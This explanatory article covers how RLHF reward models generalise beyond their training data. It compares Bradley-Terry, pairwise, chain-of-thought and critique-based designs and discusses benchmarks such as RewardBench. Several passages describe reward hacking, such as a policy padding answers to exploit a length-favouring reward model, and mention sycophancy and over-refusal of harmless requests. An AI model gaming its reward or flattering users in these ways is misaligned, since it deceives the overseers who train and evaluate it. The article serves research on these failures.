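# How AI Reward Models Generalise Within and Beyond Their Training Distribution

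## What is a reward model, and when is a case outside its training distribution?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that evaluates a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, or it takes a prompt and two answers and selects the better one. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use it to train chatbots or to choose among candidate answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard way to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

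Most people can pick the better of two answers, but nobody has a formula for a good one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". But people are slow, and an early experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), ran for two million training episodes, far more than a team of raters could have scored by hand. A reward model therefore learns from a sample of the raters' choices to predict which answers they would prefer, and its predictions are then used in place of their judgments.

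Early reward models covered a single task, such as judging summaries, but developers increasingly train general-purpose ones. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines the score r precisely: if r(x, y) > r(x, y′), for a prompt x and two answers y and y′, then the raters who generated the training data are more likely to prefer y. This definition ties the score to the particular people, prompts and answers in the training data. Whether the score is still meaningful for other people, prompts and answers has to be tested.

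### One comparison, from rater to training signal

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." One answer is "Dolphin and shark." The other is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Suppose a rater picks the shorter answer because it names exactly two animals. Another rater might reasonably have chosen the fuller list. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair, which doesn't include the rater's reason.

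The answers usually come from a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce target text, in this case good replies to instructions. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with such models and choose between two replies at every turn. They discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference and counted all the others equally. Their first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply.

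Training then adjusts the reward model so that its verdicts agree with the labels. In the most common design, the reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training pushes the number for "Dolphin and shark." above the number for the list. Other designs write the verdict as text. After tens of thousands of adjustments, the model can score any answer to any prompt, using only computation.

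Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N, a language model samples N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling and mostly set N to 16. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the scores to train the language model, which is called the policy. The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because of limits in the reward model's training data.

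### Four ways a case can differ from the training data

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks the same way as the label. In-distribution accuracy is measured on held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, and out-of-distribution accuracy on pairs whose prompts, answers or labelling criteria differ from those in training.

A case can be outside the training distribution because its prompt differs from those used in training. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers had judged all of the summaries.

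**Answers from new models.** In the opposite test, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of general instructions, but generated new answers with two versions of Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's protocol.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured separately how changes to prompts and answers affect a reward model's accuracy. They tested one small reward model, trained on English summaries, after translating the test prompts, the test answers or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. They also scrambled the prompts word by word, and accuracy fell less than they had expected even when the prompts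 were completely random. The model's scores seem to have depended little on the prompt.

New prompts can lower a reward model's accuracy, and a change of subject can lower it much more than a change of language. Translation leaves the task the same, since a good summary in French is good for the same reasons as in English. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two kinds of reward model. The more robust kind scored 97.9% on held-out mathematics data, 91.8% after a change of wording and 56.3% in a different domain, where guessing would score about 50%.

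Answers from an unfamiliar writer can do comparable damage to a reward model's accuracy. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports a reward model that agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs written by the language model it was supposed to help train. The paper attributes this to training data in which other models had written the answers, but the reward model probably hadn't been trained on these assessors' judgements either. Bai and colleagues give a single example that is easier to interpret. When a user asked how US presidential elections work, their reward models strongly preferred a fluent explanation with subtle errors to an answer that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written both answers, whereas models had written every answer in the training data, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may explain the failure.

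There is also recent evidence that reward models learn to recognise which language model wrote an answer. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on overlapping subsets of the same data, then compared its judgements of each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 language models. Which models wrote the two answers predicted the reward model's performance better than any other group of features they examined. On unseen pairs, performance dropped substantially when a generally favoured model had written the rejected answer. A reward model trained on this dataset would not have been fitted to the style of a 22nd model.

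**New raters or criteria.** The correct verdict on a pair can change while its text stays the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not shown to the reward model. They trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half of the Anthropic data, the harmlessness half, and both halves together, then tested all three on helpfulness. The models scored 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% respectively. Bai and colleagues had found that their own models did much worse than chance when tested on the criterion they had not been trained for. A score near 50% suggests that the harmlessness labels taught the model nothing about helpfulness, while a score well below 50% suggests that they taught it something close to the reverse, which is plausible if raters often prefer a refusal under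 one instruction and reject it under the other.

People given the same instructions also disagree with each other. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons they checked. A reward model that copied those workers perfectly would therefore agree with the researchers about 63% of the time, and its errors would not be a failure to learn. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than that. Verhoeven and colleagues found a subtler case in their other dataset, where reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

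At the first step of RL, the policy is normally the same SFT model whose answers the raters compared. Every update then moves the policy away from that model, causing policy-induced shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states formally that a reward model fitted to the SFT model's answers is the best available approximation for those answers, but in general stops being the best one as soon as the policy differs from the SFT model. Even unlimited labels on the SFT model's answers would not fix this. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a change from interpolation to extrapolation. With a vocabulary of V tokens (the word fragments that make up a language model's text) and answers H tokens long, there are V^H possible sequences, so any training set covers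 a tiny region of them, and RL moves the policy outside that region.

This shift has a direction, because RL moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates, whereas a new user's prompt is unfamiliar only by chance. Suppose the training pairs happened to favour terse replies such as "Dolphin and shark." The policy might then drift towards fragments shorter than any that a rater saw, and the reward model would score them by extrapolating from a trend in longer answers. The penalty on drift slows this down.

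Collecting fresh labels is the more direct remedy. In the 2019 experiment, the team planned to retrain the reward model 19 times during a run on new samples from the policy. This retraining proved important for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), too long a gap between rounds lets the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable, while too short a gap wastes information in the labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) proposes retraining the reward model on the policy's samples without asking people for new labels.

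### Out of distribution for which model?

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the data used to train the reward model. Lin and colleagues trained some reward models on UltraFeedback, some on Arena (another collection of comparisons) and some on the Anthropic data, then tested each on all three sources. The UltraFeedback test set is in-distribution for the models trained on UltraFeedback and out-of-distribution for the others.

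A case can also be inside the training distribution in one respect and outside it in another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes four reward models, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset and all tested on UltraFeedback. One of the four was trained on UltraFeedback itself, but the researchers had relabelled the test pairs with another reward model, so even this model was tested on familiar kinds of prompts and answers with labels from an unfamiliar source. The paper also treats familiarity as a matter of degree, computing how well the comparisons in a training set connect to the test distribution. This measure helped explain accuracy beyond what the size of the score gaps could explain.

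A reward model's training data are often unknown because developers do not always release them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) drew its prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them because the reward models under test might have been trained on the originals. A claim of good out-of-distribution accuracy is incomplete without the names of both the training and test datasets.

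### Shortcuts, and why a held-out split misses them

A reward model can score well on familiar data by relying on a feature that predicts the right answer only in that data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely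 on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

In a reward model, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without making an answer better. Length is the best-known candidate. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds an agreeable tone and sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user.

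The ordinary check, a random split into training and test sets, misses them because both sets inherit the dataset's imbalances. Suppose the longer answer wins in 70% of a dataset's pairs. A rule that always picks the longer answer then scores about 70% on both sets, close to the 72.3% and 72.6% that real reward models achieved in the experiments above. The same rule scores 50% on pairs where length and quality are unrelated, and zero on pairs where the better answer is always shorter. A random split can detect a model that has merely memorised its training pairs, because those pairs do not recur in the test set, but it cannot detect a rule that holds across the whole dataset. A larger sample from the same source would carry the same imbalance.

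Ye and colleagues distinguish the features that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers. They consider test data in which the quality features keep their distribution but the accompanying features no longer go with the chosen answer. A reward model that learned to rely on the accompanying features as a shortcut will be far less accurate on this data than on data from its training distribution. This describes the effect of a shortcut but doesn't establish how heavily any actual reward model depends on shortcuts. A low out-of-distribution score doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either, since the raters may have changed or the answers may be of a kind absent from the training data.

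Training a policy can itself break the correlation between length and quality. Among the answers that raters compared, longer ones may have been better because they tended to contain more. A policy trained with RL can make its answers longer without adding content, and training favours this for as long as the reward model gives higher scores for length.

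## How do Bradley-Terry and chain-of-thought reward models reach a verdict?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can judge answers in different ways. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single score in one pass through the network, and the answer with the higher score wins. A chain-of-thought reward model first writes an assessment, and its verdict depends partly on what it has written. A simpler generative design names the better answer without writing any reasoning. All three usually start from the same kind of pretrained language model. If they generalise differently after training on the same pairs, the cause must be the training loss or what the model computes before its verdict.

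### Where the Bradley-Terry formula comes from

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that suits the ranking of sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive strength u, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability u_i / (u_i + u_j). A team three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins three games in four. The score r is the natural logarithm of the strength. Replacing u with e^r, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i), gives

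P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so equal scores give 50%.

In a reward model, the competitors are two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the winner. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), this setup assumes that every answer has one fixed true value, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of raters who pick the first answer is exactly σ(r₁ − r₂). A normal distribution instead gives the Thurstonian model, which has a similar curve.

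Both formulas treat disagreement between raters as random scatter around a single true value. Suppose 60% of raters want exactly two ocean animals and 40% want the fuller list. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this only as a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of "Dolphin and shark", and cannot represent two groups of raters with opposite criteria.

Answers in preference data are also compared less often than teams in a sports league play. In a public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use as a contrast, 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a separate score for each. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model avoids this problem by computing the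 score from the text, so that training on a comparison between two answers also changes the scores of similar answers. Statisticians had already done the same for sports teams, using features such as a team's funding to predict the strength of a team that had not yet played. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine the score of a new answer, which depends entirely on the features the network has learned to use.

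### The scalar head and its loss

A language model computes a long vector of numbers for each token in its input. Normally a final layer, the language-modelling head, converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. A Bradley-Terry reward model instead has a scalar head, which converts the vector into one number. Mahan and colleagues use a linear layer, so the score is r = w · h + b, where h is the vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Other researchers use a small network. The scalar head uses the last token's vector because each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt and answer.

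Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. If m is the margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the loss for one pair is

L = −ln σ(m)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin m is 0.8, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). Its size equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.31 here. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal strength.

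At a margin of 3, the probability is 0.95, and the loss and the push are both about 0.05. The push stays above zero at every finite margin, so training goes on separating pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a margin of −3, where the model confidently contradicts the label, the loss is 3.05 and the push is 0.95. A large push is useful when the model is wrong, but a mislabelled pair gets the same push, and the pairs with the largest push late in training will include many labelling errors.

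For each pair, training moves the linear head's weights w in the direction of h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected answers, by an amount proportional to the push. Features that consistently separate the two vectors across the dataset gain weight. If correct answers and long answers both tend to win, the head gains weight on both correctness and length, in proportion to how strongly and regularly each appears in the vectors. The loss has no term that distinguishes a reason for preferring an answer from a feature that accompanies that reason, so a Bradley-Terry model can learn a shortcut such as length.

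The constant b cancels in the subtraction, and so does any amount added to the scores of every answer to one prompt. Comparisons within a prompt therefore can't establish whether an answer scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 0.4 on another. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting some comparisons across prompts, which their theory permits. They also point out that selecting good answers requires only the right order, so the scores could be any increasing transformation of the true value. That holds for best-of-N, which compares answers to a single prompt. In RL the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, because the training objective balances expected reward against the penalty on drift.

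### A verdict in one token

The generative alternative keeps the language-modelling head. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model reads an instruction, the user's prompt and both answers in one string. The instruction is to output "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. Training is ordinary next-token prediction with the correct letter as the target, and the verdict is the more probable letter.

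The mathematics is nearly the same. The model gives each letter a raw number, Z_A or Z_B, before converting its outputs to probabilities. If A and B are the only choices, the probability of A is σ(Z_A − Z_B), which is the Bradley-Terry curve. But a scalar head computes each score from one answer alone, whereas Z_A and Z_B each depend on the whole string, including both answers and their order.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent circular preferences, where raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A pairwise judge can give all three verdicts. It can therefore match raters more closely when their majority choices are circular, but its verdicts then don't identify a best answer to select.

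Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to stop the endless push described above. Their method, label smoothing, trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct letter. With smoothing factor ε, the loss becomes

L = −ln σ(m) + εm

where m is now the gap between the raw number for the correct letter and that for the wrong one. With their setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.9, a margin of about 2.2. A pair with a margin of 3 now feels a slight pull back towards 2.2, so training stops rewarding ever greater confidence.

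RL needs a reward for a single answer, so a pairwise verdict has to be converted into one. Mahan and colleagues do this by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. If the judge prefers an answer to a fixed reference answer with probability p, the score gap between them is ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.69 gives the gap of 0.8 from the earlier example. Wang and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward. The reference answer comes from the language model.

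A reward model can also judge answers one at a time. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about one solution to a mathematics problem, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Because this score reflects the model's confidence, the system can rank several solutions that all get a "Yes".

### Reasoning before the verdict

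Both designs so far must reach a verdict in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A chain-of-thought reward model first generates a reasoning trace, token by token, and then the verdict. Each new token requires another pass, and later passes can use everything written so far. The trace can therefore include a count, a recalculated sum or an interpretation of the instructions, which the model can use as input when it generates the verdict token.

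Mahan and colleagues show two such traces for the ocean-animals comparison. One comes from a model they trained on preference data. The trace first describes "Dolphin and shark." as lacking depth and detail, and the longer answer as more informative. The next point is that the longer answer names three species instead of the two requested, so the model picks the short answer, which matches the label. If the model had stopped after that first comparison, it would probably have chosen the longer answer.

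The second trace comes from the same base model, prompted to act as a judge but not trained on preferences. It assesses helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and chooses the list. Under helpfulness, it notes that one answer gives two species and the other gives more, and it counts the extra one as a merit. Writing down the difference made a check possible, but the verdict still depended on how the model weighed it, which the model would have to learn from the labels.

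Zhang and colleagues give cleaner examples from mathematics. In one, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. A verifier with a scalar output, trained to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, scored this solution 0.999. The chain-of-thought verifier recomputed the bundle as $20 × 0.8 = $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. In another problem, the solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units and gets 12%. The scalar verifier scored it 0.84 and the chain-of-thought verifier 0.25. The team picked these examples to illustrate errors that only the trace catches, so they don't show how often a trace helps.

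A model has to learn to write useful traces, but preference datasets don't contain any. The simplest recipe asks a language model to judge training examples and keeps the traces whose verdict matches the label. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the kept traces are poor, because a worthless argument reaches the right verdict half the time when there are only two options. They improved the traces by showing the model that writes them a reference solution with the right answer, then leaving that solution out when training the verifier. Mahan and colleagues had their model generate its own traces. One variant trains only on traces with correct verdicts, and another also uses those with incorrect verdicts, by training the model to prefer the correct ones.

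### The trace as a hidden variable

A chain-of-thought judge can write different traces about the same pair, and they can lead to different verdicts. The probability that it prefers answer A is therefore an average over every trace t that it might write:

P(A) = Σ P(t) × P(A | t)

where all the probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the two answers. Imagine that 60% of a model's traces on the ocean-animals pair count the species and then give A a probability of 0.95, while the other 40% praise the longer answer's detail and give A only 0.20. The overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65. Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a real model, because the number of possible traces is astronomical. Running the judge once gives one sample from it. Always taking the most probable next token makes the result repeatable, but it still follows only one trace, and its verdict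 need not be the one that the average favours.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) combines the Bradley-Terry formula with chain-of-thought reasoning. The model writes a separate reasoning trace about each answer, then gives a probability of "Yes" to the question of whether the answer is good. The average of that probability over traces is the answer's strength u. If the chosen answer averages 0.9 and the rejected one 0.4, the probability of the correct order is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69, the same as for standard Bradley-Terry scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

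Training becomes harder, however, because the loss now contains the logarithm of an average. If two equally likely traces give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of their average is −0.69, but the average of their logarithms is −1.20. A method that scores each trace separately and averages the results would therefore optimise a different quantity, which penalises a single bad trace much more heavily. Feng and colleagues derive a way to estimate the correct gradient from sampled traces. Like the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient, this gradient contains as a factor the probability that the model gives to the wrong order.

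### What majority voting can and can't correct

Sampling several traces and taking the most common verdict gives a better estimate of which side the average favours. The textbook calculation is encouraging. If five traces are independent and each reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

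With 32 independent traces the figure would be about 99%.

Real gains are far smaller. Mahan and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 reasoning traces, which raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and by 4.6 points on held-out pairs from UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. On RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, the gain was 3.8 points for the judge trained on UltraFeedback and 4.9 points for the judge trained on UltraInteract.

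The calculation fails because the traces all come from one model reading one pair, and some pairs mislead that model nearly every time. Suppose a judge's traces are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy with a single trace is 70%, as before. Five votes make it almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, for a total of about 75%, and more votes can't raise it above that. A gain of five points is close to what Mahan and colleagues measured. Voting averages out random differences between traces but makes shared errors more certain, so a vote over thirty-two traces won't correct a judge that generally treats extra detail as a merit.

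Voting can preserve the confidence behind each verdict. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 traces, which separates a narrow decision from a clear one. One of their examples contains an algebra error that turns −13 into −23/2. In the trace they print, the model finds the error and answers "No", but the average score was 0.438, so it must have missed the error in many of the other traces.

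### Critique first, then a score

A hybrid design generates a written critique before a scalar head scores the answer. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) puts a language-modelling head and a scalar head on one network. The language-modelling head writes a critique of a single answer, and the scalar head then returns a score based on the prompt, answer and critique together. In the paper's example, the user asks how to improve reward models, and the answer recommends better data and better preference models. The critique is that the answer leaves out critiques, and the reward is 0.379. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with each score now also depending on a critique, plus the usual next-token loss on the critique text, weighted by λ.

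Training has three stages. First, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes critiques of the chosen and rejected answers, and the reward model learns to imitate them. Next, the reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, the reward model trains on both losses together, using its own critiques. The originals are replaced because the scalar head receives only the reward model's own critiques in use. Training it on the larger model's critiques would create a distribution shift even if the prompts and answers stayed the same. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the replacement, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

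*MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains reward models for multimodal systems, uses a similar pair of heads and adds the two losses without weighting them. The researchers expand human annotations to produce the target critiques. During training, the scoring head reads these target critiques (teacher forcing), but in use it reads critiques the model generates. Ankner and colleagues' result suggests that this mismatch could reduce accuracy, though the effect might not carry over because *MM-RLHF* uses different data and a different source of critiques.

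The hybrid of Ankner and colleagues beat a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs by 4.65 points at the smaller size and 5.84 at the larger, but some of this gain may come from richer supervision during training rather than from writing a critique at the time of judgement. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labelled the pairs, and the hybrid learned from its explanations as well as its choices, while the Bradley-Terry model had only the choices. An experiment by Feng and colleagues also suggests that the critique itself may contribute less than the gain implies. They prompted a 3-billion-parameter model with no training in critique to write thoughts about each answer, then trained a Bradley-Terry model on the answers and thoughts together. Thoughts of this quality made almost no difference to accuracy, which changed from 69.2% to 69.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, from 58.7% to 59.6% on instruction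 following and from 77.2% to 78.1% on mathematics.

Hybrids can also average scores over several critiques, but this has limits, as voting does. Ankner and colleagues sampled up to sixteen critiques per answer and averaged the scores. Accuracy rose only on the reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. On those questions, the smaller model improved consistently only when the answers were one or two sentences long. On longer answers, its accuracy fell beyond eight critiques. Averaging did not improve best-of-N selection.

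### Cost, order and ties

These designs require very different amounts of computation. The table below shows how much each needs to rank 16 answers to one prompt, with each trace or critique limited to 1,000 tokens, as in Feng et al. The pairwise rows assume that the judge compares all 120 pairs in both orders.

| Design | Judgements | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 16 | None |
| Pairwise verdict token | 240 | One token each |
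| Pairwise trace, then verdict | 240 | Up to 240,000 tokens |
| Critique of each answer, then scalar score | 16 | Up to 16,000 tokens |

A vote over 32 traces would raise the third figure to 7.7 million tokens. Other schemes need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament needs 15, and comparing every answer with one reference needs 16, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. Generation is still slow, because a model can read all the tokens of an answer in parallel but has to write a trace one token at a time. Writing a single trace per episode would have added up to two billion tokens to the early RL experiment with two million training episodes. Feng and colleagues say they tested generative judges without voting to keep inference costs realistic.

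Many pairwise judges also have position bias, meaning that they favour an answer partly because it comes first or second. One remedy is to run both orders and average the results, as Wang and colleagues do when computing a reward. *J1* (2025), which uses RL to train judges that reason before deciding, lists remedies that apply during training, such as presenting every pair in both orders and rewarding consistent verdicts. Scalar heads, hybrids and generative judges of single answers avoid position bias because they read only one answer at a time.

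Averaging accuracy over the two answer orders can hide position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders, so the same judge scores zero. *J1* reports that its single-answer judge outperformed its pairwise judge on this measure.

A pairwise judge has the advantage of being able to compare the two answers directly. If they differ in one line of a calculation, it can check that line. A single-answer judge has to score each answer on an absolute scale without seeing the other. The pairwise format is still common in current work. For example, *EnGRICH* (2026) compares seven judges with different training, all of which write a critique and then choose A or B.

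Ties are mostly a problem for judges that write their scores as text. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as a typical output, and on such a coarse scale two answers of different quality will often get the same score. A scalar head almost never produces an exact tie because its scores can differ in the fourth decimal place, though a difference that small means very little. Pairwise judges can also tie if they pick the first answer shown in both orders, because the two verdicts then cancel out. Averaging scores over several traces can break ties. Two answers that might each get a 3 or a 4 in a single run will have different averages if one scores 3, 4 and 4 and the other scores 3, 3 and 4. In the *J1* experiments, extra sampling reduced ties and raised position-consistent accuracy for judges with 8 billion and 70 billion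 parameters.

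## How is generalisation measured, and what do the tests leave out?

The first labelled pairs researchers used to compare reward models came from the test portions of early preference datasets, such as the Anthropic helpfulness data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters disagreed so often on those pairs that even an excellent model would score only 60% to 70%. Newer training sets such as UltraFeedback had no public test portion. A model can also use the same shortcuts on held-out pairs as on training pairs from the same source, so a test of generalisation needs pairs that differ from the training data, preferably in a way the researchers chose.

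### Early tests with controlled shifts

In 2023 two groups built such tests by altering the data. LeVine and colleagues translated prompts and answers separately. They also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. They sorted verdicts into ten bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. The average difference was 14.5 percentage points with everything in English, 10.8 with translated prompts and 20.0 with translated answers.

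The researchers then replaced, inserted and deleted random words in the answers. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence also fell, and calibration was better than on ordinary answers. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning sign for slightly unusual answers, which are probably what a policy produces early in RL.

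LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two scores alone, using −ln(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). This measure ranked a pair with translated answers as less familiar than an ordinary pair about 73% of the time, and a pair with a translated prompt 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. One likely reason for the weak result is that the measure depends on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt.

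This kind of test can show whether a loss of accuracy comes from the prompts or from the answers. But LeVine and colleagues tested only one reward model on one task, and they warn that the original label may no longer be correct once an answer is badly scrambled.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023), by Clymer, Baker and colleagues, covers many more shifts but changes prompts and answers together. Each shift in its test set, GENIES, goes from a source to a target, such as from easy code to hard code, from short answers to long ones, or from mathematics to arguments from a debate forum. Other targets concern unwanted traits such as sycophancy and reward-seeking. The researchers compared several ways of adapting a model on the source, and none was consistently the best on the targets. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, had the highest score on the shift from mathematics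 to debate, at 0.28. On the shift from short to long answers it scored 0.00, while a baseline labelled "Random" scored 0.52, so a good result on one shift is weak evidence about another.

### RewardBench and why it was out of distribution

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024 as a shared test for all kinds of reward models. Each item is a preference pair. The team looked for pairs in which one answer is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a factual error, instead of relying on raters' votes.

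The four main sections contain 2,985 items. Chat has 358, many of which pair an answer from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model. Chat Hard has 456, including pairs in which both answers look good but the rejected one responds to a slightly different prompt. Safety has 740. The right choice in most of these is a refusal, but 250 contain harmless requests with alarming words, which the model should help with. Reasoning has 1,431. Its code items pair a working program with a buggy one, and the two may differ by only a token or two. Its mathematics items pair a human's correct solution with a language model's incorrect one.

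Most reward models of the time had learned from ratings of general chat answers. RewardBench tested them on new kinds of prompts, with answers from other writers and a stricter criterion, which made it a reasonable out-of-distribution test, but a low score did not show which of these changes was responsible. Its fifth section, made of older test sets, was out-of-distribution for only some models. UltraRM-13b had been trained on the training portions of those sets, but the Starling models had not.

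The best of more than 80 models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 with the fifth section included at half weight, and 90.8 on the four main sections alone. Papers report both versions, so a two-point difference between papers may come from the scoring formula.

An overall score can also hide opposite weaknesses. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal on only 18% of the dangerous requests but preferred the helpful answer on 94.8% of the harmless ones with alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat showed the reverse pattern, with 93.0% and 41.6%. On one set of Chat Hard items, where the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt, Starling-RM-34B scored 31.3%, well below chance, so it usually preferred the answer to the wrong prompt. High scores can also mislead, because a model that merely recognised human writing would do well on the mathematics items. Later test sets such as RM-Bench and reWordBench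 vary style or wording to expose reliance on such cues.

### Overlap with the training data

A public benchmark may stop being out-of-distribution as new training sets appear. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Skywork-Reward*) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs. The larger one ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. While they were writing the paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

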